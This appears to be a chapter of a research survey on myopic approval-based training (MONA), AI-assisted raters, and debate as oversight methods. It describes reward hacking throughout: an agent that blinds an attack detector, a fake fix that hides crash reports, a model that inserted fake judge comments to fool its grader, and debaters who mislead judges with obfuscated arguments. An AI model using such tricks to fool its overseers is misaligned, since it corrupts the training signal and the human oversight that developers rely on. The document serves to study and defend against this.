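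Hindsight can also help against single-step hacks. In 2025 Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters a simulated outcome of an AI's response, to stop chatbots from learning to say whatever pleases people at the time. A user who sees that flattering advice didn't help in the simulation may rate it lower. Farquhar and colleagues respond that using hindsight encourages multi-step hacks, and that for future superhuman models it would be safer to keep approval based on foresight and reduce flattery by other means.

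How long the rater waits before judging a step also matters. Shah recommends letting the rater see the step's immediate result, such as the page that a click opens, and Theorem 3.1 already includes the state right after a step among the things the agent has an incentive to control. Each further step the rater waits to see allows a longer hack, much as a longer optimisation horizon does.

### A rater who learns from experience

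Christiano raised a harder problem in a discussion about overseeing an AI that defends a computer system. Sometimes a rater expects a step to work only because similar steps have worked before. The rater doesn't look at what the current step led to, so the approval seems to obey MONA's rule, but Christiano thinks the risks of outcome reward can still return.

One of his questioners described a case that shows how (the numbers here are invented). Suppose a network suffers 20 attacks a month, and the rater has seen the results of a hundred kinds of defence. The best honest defence cuts the reported attacks to 10. Another confuses the attack detector, which then reports none. A rater who relies on these results will rate the defence that confuses the detector highest and approve similar proposals from then on.

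Theorem 3.1 still applies within each attempt. Myopic training gives the agent no credit for teaching the rater a false lesson, because the benefit comes in later attempts. But the rater now selects steps by their measured results, and the agent learns whatever the rater selects. This selection is slower than outcome reward and works only on kinds of step that the rater recognises as similar to earlier ones. Over enough attempts, it could still favour many of the same hacks.

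The questioner pointed out that people who made every decision themselves could make the same mistake. They could, but they would try far fewer defences than an agent does in training, so they would be less likely to find one that blinds the detector. Christiano had made the related point earlier that people usually understand why their own sophisticated decisions work, unless they get lucky or run a very powerful search. He considers such searches dangerous for the same reason.

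The rater could approve only steps they understand the reasons for. Christiano objects that this would make the agent uncompetitive, because much intelligent behaviour may depend on regularities that nobody can yet explain. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A model trained on historical data could use such regularities, but an agent with such a rater would have no incentive to.

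Amplification might eventually supply the missing explanation, but Christiano suspects that this might not happen until the agent is much more capable, and by then there would be new steps whose benefits are even harder to explain. He also finds it unclear what it would mean to accept only actions that people understand, since any action has many consequences that they understand and many that they don't.

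Human raters cannot forget everything they have learned from experience, so what matters is where that experience comes from. Records from before the agent existed cannot contain its hacks, although they may contain other people's mistakes. Results checked by a separate method are also safer. If a rater keeps learning from the same detector that the agent might fool, the training comes much closer to ordinary reinforcement learning with a delay.

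### A helper trained on outcomes

An AI assistant can draw on far more past outcomes than a person remembers. Suppose a company trains a model on the results of thousands of projects and lets the rater consult it about each step. The rater still sees no results from the current project. But if the model has learned that a certain kind of step leads to high measured returns, it may recommend the first half of a hack even though no one, including the agent, has planned the second half. MONA is meant to get its foresight from people, but here the model supplies it, even if the agent remains perfectly myopic.

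Ought describes a more limited use of such a model for its business adviser, where predictions of long-term business metrics decide only between actions that look about equally good to people in advance. This rules out any step that looks bad to a person, but it gives less protection against a subtle hack, which looks as good as the honest alternatives and could win the tie-break because the metric overrates it. Ought also expects strong pressure to optimise the parts of AI systems for overall metrics, so the predictions might soon be used for more than breaking ties.

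*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* comes close to testing an outcome-trained helper. One model learned to predict the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour, and another learned to predict the probability that it belonged to a hack. The difference between these probabilities served as approval. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the job as intended in only 11.9% of games.

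This isn't a clean test, because the second model had learned to recognise the hack. A developer who could label hacks so reliably would have less need for MONA. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, so the agent may not have had time to find the models' weaknesses. A better test would train the helper only on the flawed score that developers can observe, and then train an agent on the helper's approval for as long as ordinary reinforcement learning takes to find the hack.

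## Do AI assistants make people better raters?

An AI assistant can help a rater without revealing what a step led to. It might point out a fault in the proposal, find a relevant document, or recommend a score. This help doesn't break MONA's rule against using outcomes, so if it makes raters more accurate, it should raise the approval ceiling.

A written critique lists problems in the agent's work and leaves the rater to decide whether they are real. Search-based help gives the rater quotations from the web or the project's own files. A suggested verdict tells the rater how the assistant would judge the work, usually with reasons and sometimes with a confidence level. Confidence-based routing instead divides the cases, keeping the model's verdict where the model is confident and giving the rest to a person to judge.

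Researchers call the hope behind all this complementarity. If people and models make different mistakes, some combination of the two should beat either alone.

### One assisted rating from start to finish

In the example below, the agent working on the program that keeps crashing proposes a step that only stops the program from reporting crashes. The details are invented, but the procedures come from real studies.

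The agent describes its change as a fix and asks for approval. A rating model judges the proposal 50 times, and 29 of those judgements favour approval. That gives a confidence of 58%, below the 62% cut-off, so the case goes to a person.

The rater sees the proposal, the code it would change and three notes from the assistant. In the first note, the assistant quotes the lines the agent wants to add and points out that they catch the error and discard it. In the second, it quotes the manual to confirm that errors handled this way never reach the crash report. In the third, it claims that the change would also break the login page. The rater opens the code, confirms the first two notes, finds that the third is wrong, and scores the step as worthless. Training uses that score without anyone having run the program.

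The assistant was able to correct the rater's overestimate of a bad step because the fault was visible in the proposal. If the agent had proposed rewriting the whole component, the rater would have needed to know whether the agent could finish the job, which no one can determine from the code or the manual.

### Critics that find flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid raters to find flaws in short summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from a language model. The raters who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. To check that these flaws were real, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The share of valid criticisms barely changed, at 71% with critiques and 73%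 without.

The same study found that models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and this gap showed no clear sign of shrinking in larger models. This limits how much they can help with approval, because a rater can't check a suspicion that comes without an explanation.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code instead of summaries. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent 50 minutes on a review. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

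CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw both the answer and the critique judged that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second raters marked such answers down that far only 6% of the time.

But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and its longer critiques included more real bugs and more false ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering its findings.

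McAleese and colleagues wanted better ratings to train better models, but they did not test the training stage because it was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, and warned that critics might introduce consistent errors into the ratings.

Later work has tried to control the false alarms. *PaperCritic* (2026) trains a reviewer of scientific papers on a reward that combines the soundness of its points with its coverage of a reference list. Soundness is itself hard to measure. When three experts graded 226 review points, their agreement with one another scored 0.597, about the same as their agreement with a model (0.624).

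### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared nine ways of helping raters check facts. The raters, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, judged the accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Specially trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct labels.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and used the share of remaining runs that agreed with the majority verdict as its confidence.

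Working alone, the model was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, or 84.7% according to an appendix. But the human majority did better than the model on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or less, scoring 71.3% to the model's 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the model decide the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain over the model alone is small because people decided only about one sentence in seven, and were about 11 points more accurate on those.

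The researchers then asked whether help would make people better still on the difficult sentences. They split new raters into ten groups, one without help and nine with different displays. Three of the groups show the pattern:

| What the raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
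| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The figure of 45% follows from the others in its row and the model's accuracy.)

Only the quotations, shown without the model's reasoning or verdict, gave a statistically significant improvement. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did best when the model was right and far worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, because they trusted it more than they should have. Neither warnings that the assistant could be mistaken nor a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of sufficiently accurate raters prevented this over-reliance. Search results without selected quotations and a display of two assistants arguing for opposite verdicts each made almost no difference.

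Quotations may work better because they can be useful even when the model's conclusion from them is wrong. A rater who sees only the sources has to reach their own conclusion.

With quotations for the raters and a majority vote, people and the model together reached 91.3%. Comparing this with the 89.3% from the first round slightly favors the assistant, because the 91.3% round was open to people who had already done the task.

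By a later round, practice had raised the accuracy of individual raters without help from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Routing still helped, bringing the combination to 90.3%, but adding quotations raised that only to 90.5%. On the difficult sentences, the fullest display, with verdicts and confidence levels, now lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

This result is discouraging for efforts to raise the approval ceiling, because the best form of help improved inexperienced raters but had no measurable effect on practised ones. A developer training an agent on approval would presumably hire practised raters, and needs help that lets them do more than they already can.

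### When people stop correcting the model

Search-based help suits fact-checking unusually well because the answer is often on a web page. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,886 questions on a wider range of material, including science problems, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Routing raised the model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

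Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions the model had answered wrongly, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

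Some of the same researchers then ran a larger study on tasks closer to overseeing AI, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. Raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether an agent's record of its work looked suspicious, whether a household robot should obey an instruction, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Other questions tested facts, reasoning and fairness. Three people answered each question without help, three others with one kind of help, and another three with a second kind.

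In one kind, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up to three candidate answers with reasons. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from copying its top answer. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

Without help, a majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the majority was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 78.0%.

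Help hardly changed the average. It was 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But it changed which questions people got right:

| | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | up 7.3 points | down from 36.7% to 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | up 11.5 points | down from 36.2% to 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, average accuracy rose by two points, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The average alone would have made this help look like a success. With Sonnet's help, even choosing perfectly between the person's answer and the model's would have given only about 72% accuracy, down from 78%, because both were now wrong on more of the same questions.

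The records show some of the reasons. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one on the deception questions, and 16% did on the questions about preferred replies. With Gemini's method, raters often had little left to do. On the largest set of questions, which covered cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

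In one deception question, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group. The AI chose one that made sense only if the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI said it had no information about it. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's candidate answers included that one, along with the argument that the AI had truthfully said it did not know. Two of the three assisted raters chose the argument that the AI was truthful.

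These comparisons have weaknesses. Shi and colleagues gathered the three sets of ratings in separate studies and could not show that they had assigned people at random. The two kinds of help also came from different models. Neither assistant could search the web, so the study did not test the quotations that had worked best for Jain and colleagues. Candidate answers lowered accuracy on the fact-checking questions by 26.3 points, perhaps partly because the assistant could not search. Still, the loss of corrections appears with both kinds of help and matches the earlier fact-checking results.

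Smaller studies had similar results. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who liked AI less let fewer errors through when checking AI-written labels. In a feasibility study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but a shared critique could easily make independent opinions more alike in this way.

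### Why routing added so little

Shi and colleagues also tried to choose between the person's answer and the model's after collecting both. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and answer source. Even with the routing rule that did best in each test, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of person and model. Some combinations did help. The table compares the accuracy of people, models and routing in the three studies, using majority votes for people:

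| | People without help | Model | Routing between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3%, or 91.3% with quotations |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues (held-out questions, Sonnet) | 64.6% | 67.0% | about 68% |

On the held-out questions in the last row, a perfect choice would have reached 79.1%.

Routing needs a model that is less confident when it is wrong. The fact-checking model came close, partly because researchers could run it dozens of times and count how often its answers agreed. In the 2026 study, when a correct and an incorrect answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct one about 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models were also sometimes consistently wrong. On unsafe instructions to household robots, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in every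 sample for 39 questions that people had answered correctly, so a rule based on its consistency never sent those questions to a person.

A model's criticism of its own answers may be a better guide to what people should check than random selection. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model answered about 70% of a set of questions about medical images correctly, and people could check about 30% of its answers. Checking random answers raised accuracy to 78.9%, while checking answers the model selected through self-criticism raised it to 86.9%. Using other models as critics worked about as well. However, these figures are based on the assumption that people correct every error they are shown, which is optimistic given how many errors assisted raters missed in the other studies.

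### What over-reliance does to training

All these accuracies were measured on fixed sets of questions, but training pushes an agent towards steps that its rater overrates. If the rater follows the assistant, these include steps that the assistant wrongly recommends, so such steps can become more common as training goes on.

Gemini's help raised people's accuracy by 11.5 points on questions Gemini got right and lowered it by 14.4 points on questions it got wrong. Gemini was wrong on about 37% of the questions, so its help improved accuracy overall. If that share rose above 44% and nothing else changed, people would do better without help.

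An agent needs only one dependable weakness to exploit. Suppose it learns that the assistant recommends any step that comes with a reassuring test report. Raters who check for themselves will reject some of these steps, which makes the trick less rewarding. If raters follow the assistant, the trick works nearly every time and training will favour it, even though the raters may still score very well on an ordinary set of test questions.

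Over-reliance also weakens MONA's protection against manipulation, which is stronger when raters understand the case for a step than when they take an assistant's verdict on trust. A busy rater can start deferring to the assistant without anyone having decided to let a model approve steps. Confidence-based routing openly delegates approval to the model whenever its confidence is high. Collusion between the assistant and the agent would be worse, but the protection can weaken without it.

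Shi and colleagues suggest giving raters evidence instead of answers, and asking for their own judgement before they see any advice. The fact-checking results support the first idea, at least for inexperienced raters. Developers could also keep measuring how well raters check independently by planting known faults, as the critique studies did, selecting those the assistant recommends anyway, and counting how many the raters still catch.

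### Judging a step before anyone takes it

Approval means judging unfinished work, but most of this evidence comes from judgements of finished work or questions with fixed answers. Saunders and colleagues tested judgements of finished summaries, McAleese and colleagues of finished code, and Jain and colleagues of finished sentences. The questions in Xu and colleagues' study, and most of those in the 2026 safety study, had fixed answers or concerned completed conversations and agent records. In these tasks, a rater could in principle find the error by looking hard enough.

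The household-robot questions are the most similar to approval because raters had to decide whether the robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it, which required thinking about the consequences. People were good at this without help. Among instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, excluding the longest tasks, they refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. Help made them less careful, lowering their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions, although they became better at accepting safe plans.

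So on the only group of questions that resembles step-level approval, AI assistance weakened the check that matters most for safety. But raters only answered yes-or-no questions about danger. They didn't have to estimate how far an action would advance a long project, the task where they are likely to need the most help.

*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) tested critiques of behavioural experiments before anyone ran them. One system based its critiques on simulated participants. Where two sets of critiques covered different questions, four of the paper's authors rated this system's comments at 2.44 out of 3 on average, against 1.53 for comments by people. Approval raters could use this kind of critique when judging a plan. However, the ratings measured whether the comments seemed valid and important, not whether the problems would have appeared in the real experiment.

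To test foresight directly, researchers could ask experienced raters to score proposed steps with and without an assistant's help. They would then continue the task many times from each step and compare the scores with the results. The raters would not see these results, and the agent's reward would not depend on them. This would show whether assistants can help people recognise promising rewrites as well as disguised failures. The studies described here offer some evidence that assistants help with disguised failures, but almost none that they help with promising rewrites.

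## Can debate help a rater judge a step before it is taken?

Raters with one AI assistant tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Debate adds a second model that is rewarded for showing where the first one is wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for questions too hard for people to judge directly. They mostly discuss questions with definite answers, but note that an agent acting in an environment would need one debate per action. That debate can take place before the action, so its verdict can serve as approval.

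### One debate about one step

One model defends the proposed step, another attacks it, and the rater, whom this literature calls the judge, reads the exchange and decides. The judge can be a person or a model weaker than the debaters. If the judge gives the step a score r between 0 and 1, the rewards are

defender: r

opponent: 1 − r

agent that proposed the step: r

Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is always the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty to score them by, so both could be rewarded for telling the same lie.

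Suppose an agent working for an online shop wants to reorganise the customer records in the live database now and write tests later. The defender gives three reasons to approve the step: no other program reads the records in their old form, the change takes under a minute, and last night's backup can undo it. The opponent ignores the first two and replies that no backup ran last night. The defender concedes this but says that the database also logs every change, so the shop could rebuild its records from the last good backup, which is nine days old. The opponent answers that the log goes back only three days. The judge confirms this in the settings file and scores the step at 0.1. The agent and the defender each receive 0.1, and the opponent receives 0.9.

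The case for the step depended on being able to undo it, so one false claim was enough to defeat it, and the judge did not need to understand the database or examine the other two reasons. A full case for a step is a tree of claims, each resting on further claims, and a debate follows a single branch. The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An honest opponent steers the debate towards the weak branch, where a dishonest defender has to protect each lie with another until the argument reaches something the judge can check.

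Debate is harder to apply when a case combines many pieces of weak evidence, because no single piece is decisive. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the defender has overstated it.

A step can also be harmless but still a poor choice. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters recommend holiday destinations, and either can win by naming a better one. Likewise, the opponent in the database debate could argue for writing the tests first. If the judge can compare two steps, the defender can be sure of winning only by proposing the best step that either debater can think of.

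### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replace the judge with an algorithm, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If a model can show it a solution, x, it can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an opponent can then reply with y, the first debater wins only when

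there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. By the theorem, for any such problem, some judge of this limited kind will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

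Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a simulation with a million steps. One gives the final result and the simulation's state halfway through. The other says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, and leave to experiments the questions of whether people judge well enough and whether training produces good play.

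"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which a judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater gives a long argument that both sides know contains a flaw, but neither can find it.

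For example, a fast test can show that a large number has factors without finding them, and nobody knows a fast way to find them in general. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows this is false but must guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten more, and as this continues, the opponent will almost certainly end up in a range with no factor.

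The database debate could go the same way. The defender might list 200 programs that use the records and claim that each will survive the change. The opponent may have good reason to expect that a few will fail but not know which ones. A judge who rejects a step only when shown a specific fault would approve this one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which the debater arguing for the right answer can expect to win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning was short.

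*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that sub-claim. Each round checks the estimator's new probabilities against its earlier ones, and the last round checks them against human judgement. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the direction correctly.

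Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover who can answer its own sub-claims, and whose argument is stable in a sense explained below, receives at least a fixed positive reward on average, whatever the estimator does. Against any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average reward close to the reward for its share of correct answers. The proof constructs this estimator using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so it doesn't show that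 training would find one. The computing power the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, so that number has to stay small.

An argument is stable if small errors in its sub-claims cause only small errors in its conclusion. More precisely, if each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. When two thirds of studies favour a drug, the claim that most studies favour it has a ρ of 4. A plan that needs ten things to go right has a ρ of 10, because ten separate risks of 1% can add up to 10%. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, three rounds would take about 64 debates for the drug claim and 1,000 for the plan.

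This is a drawback for judging steps, since long projects often depend on everything in a chain going right. If the prover has only an unstable argument for a step, the method rejects the step even if it is good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't require stability, so the method can still protect a rater from bad steps with obscure flaws.

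### Accuracy with real judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Another 2024 study found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judges answer directly.

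*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Judges first chose between two statements. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which could be the false one. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The five experiments with people had 507 participants.

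| Judge | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | not tested | 72.3% → 47.5% |

People improved with debate but not with an adviser. However, the debate group started lower, and its score of 57.6% is modest when guessing gives 50%. Majority votes after the debate scored higher, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when the votes of more confident judges counted for more. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve the scores further.

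The results for AI judges ranged from a clear gain to a collapse. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their experiments, one model attempted programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this judge with one that heard only the first model, using a score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally.

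Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debaters and judge, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings where it helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true in the other two. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. With only five pairings, this explanation of when debate helps is tentative.

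Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and that rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. So for scoring finished answers, much of debate's benefit may come from a single good critic. In the successful pairings, the judge accepted incorrect answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

### When debate supplies the training reward

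Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the answers were correct. The judge saw only the solution in the comparison runs, whereas in the debate runs a second copy of the model in training criticised the solution before the judge decided, and was rewarded for winning.

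Without the critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain in the peak, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

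The critics found ways to fool the judge too. In preliminary runs they won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. The limit also keeps a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Critics told to confirm correct solutions still learned to find fault with them, because they got no reward for agreeing. Against a weaker judge, they invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply to the critic largely offset the judge's weakness, so rebuttals may be useful in training even though they barely affected verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

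A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

### Debating what has not happened yet

Debaters can't quote the outcome of a step that hasn't been taken. By contrast, a maths answer is already right or wrong when the judge sees it, and a debater can settle an argument about a text by quoting it. Irving and colleagues note that debate about a coin flip is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, and a forecast's outcome is still unknown when the judge has to decide.

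Debate can still settle the parts of a forecast that depend on present facts. Whether the shop could recover from a failed change depended on a backup and a log, and the judge could check both. The judge has less to check in other forecasts, such as whether an agent could finish rewriting the crashing component.

Chance makes this worse, because the method of halving a simulation works only if each step has one correct result. When several results are possible, a dishonest debater can pick the ones that suit their case. In the database debate, the opponent might describe ten events that end with the shop losing its orders, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before. The judge would find any single event likely, but the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening.

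An honest debater could answer a story that ends badly with an equally plausible one that ends well. That would show that stories cannot settle the question, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a fair forecast. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. Prover-estimator debate at least requires the debaters to state probabilities, but its last round compares them with human judgement, which is just another forecast when the event is in the future.

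Debate will probably be better at exposing bad steps than at winning approval for surprising good ones, because an opponent can always name something that might go wrong with an ambitious plan. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to recognise correct solutions, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth. For the crashing program, debate might expose the fake fix but fail to win approval for the rewrite.

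In the 2020 exchange with Shah about myopic training, Ngo expected that debates about which actions to take would benefit greatly if the judge could refer to the actions' later outcomes. A judge who waited a week could see whether the shop had lost any records, but scoring with that hindsight would restore the incentive that MONA removes.

### In what sense debate is myopic

Debaters do plan ahead within a debate. The verdict rewards everything a debater said, so training can teach it to concede a small point early in order to win a larger one later. Nothing in the outside world has to change while they argue, however, and the judge decides before the agent acts:

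proposed step → arguments → verdict → approval

What later happens to the database does not affect anyone's reward for this debate. This holds only if the debaters can read files but not change them, each debate has its own reward, and nobody rescores a debate once the results are known.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses a stricter definition of myopia, under which a model chooses its output by a fixed standard and not by the consequences. A debater that chooses its words for their effect on the judge would not be myopic in this sense. Debate can therefore preserve MONA's protection against hacks that depend on later steps, but it still rewards debaters for misleading the judge about the current step. The only defence against this is an opponent who can expose the deception and a judge who takes the opponent's argument into account.

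### Would the agent learn to fool the judges?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in the comments on the post that presented MONA. He sketched how the method might train an agent to use a computer. The agent would take a trillion small actions, amounting to ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. For each action, three models would use 10,000 tokens to debate and judge how good it looked, without seeing its results. He objected that the agent would learn to produce actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing. He added that amplification might let the judges improve along with the agent.

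His figures imply a thousand tokens of debate for every token of action. Shah recommended much larger steps of perhaps 100 such actions each, which would cut the ratio to about ten to one.

Shah also doubted the objection, because the agent in the sketch seemed too weak to hack its judge. He thought an agent that weak didn't need debate, since an ordinary human rater or perhaps a language model would be enough.

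Caleb Biddulph, another co-author of the MONA paper, independently thought of debating each step. He would use copies of the agent as debaters and judge, unless they seemed likely to collude. The plan works only if a person helped by AI debaters is hard enough to fool. He considered this a safe assumption if the agent is below superhuman level and reasons for less than a million tokens. Beyond those limits, the rater might become so confused that their approval was unrelated to usefulness. Even then, he argued, it is harder to fool a person about one step than about the result of a task that took weeks.

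Later experiments suggest that Kokotajlo's worry deserves more weight than Shah gave it, at least for AI judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning easily exploit AI judges of maths answers when the judges have no special training. Kenton and colleagues, who include Shah, saw the same with a model that started out slightly worse at the problems than its judge. Each solution in their experiment was a single step in MONA's sense, with no later step to prepare for, but this did not keep the judge reliable when it had no critic. Adding an opponent with a strict word limit helped.

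## Can a hard judgement be split into easy ones?

A debate about a step follows one branch of the argument for it. A more thorough rater would have someone examine every branch, then combine the findings into a score. If each piece of the argument is small enough to judge reliably, a team could in principle judge steps that none of its members understands as a whole. Ought and others call this approach factored cognition.

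### A rater who consults the agent

Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents needed a very capable rater, and in 2014 he suggested getting one by having the rater ask the agent for help. For example, the rater could ask for help from the agent that proposes to reorganise an online shop's customer records.

1. Before the agent acts, the rater has to say how good the step is.
2. The rater isn't sure, and asks the agent which programs read the records in their old form.
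3. Answering is also a step, so the agent gives the answer that it expects the rater to score most highly.
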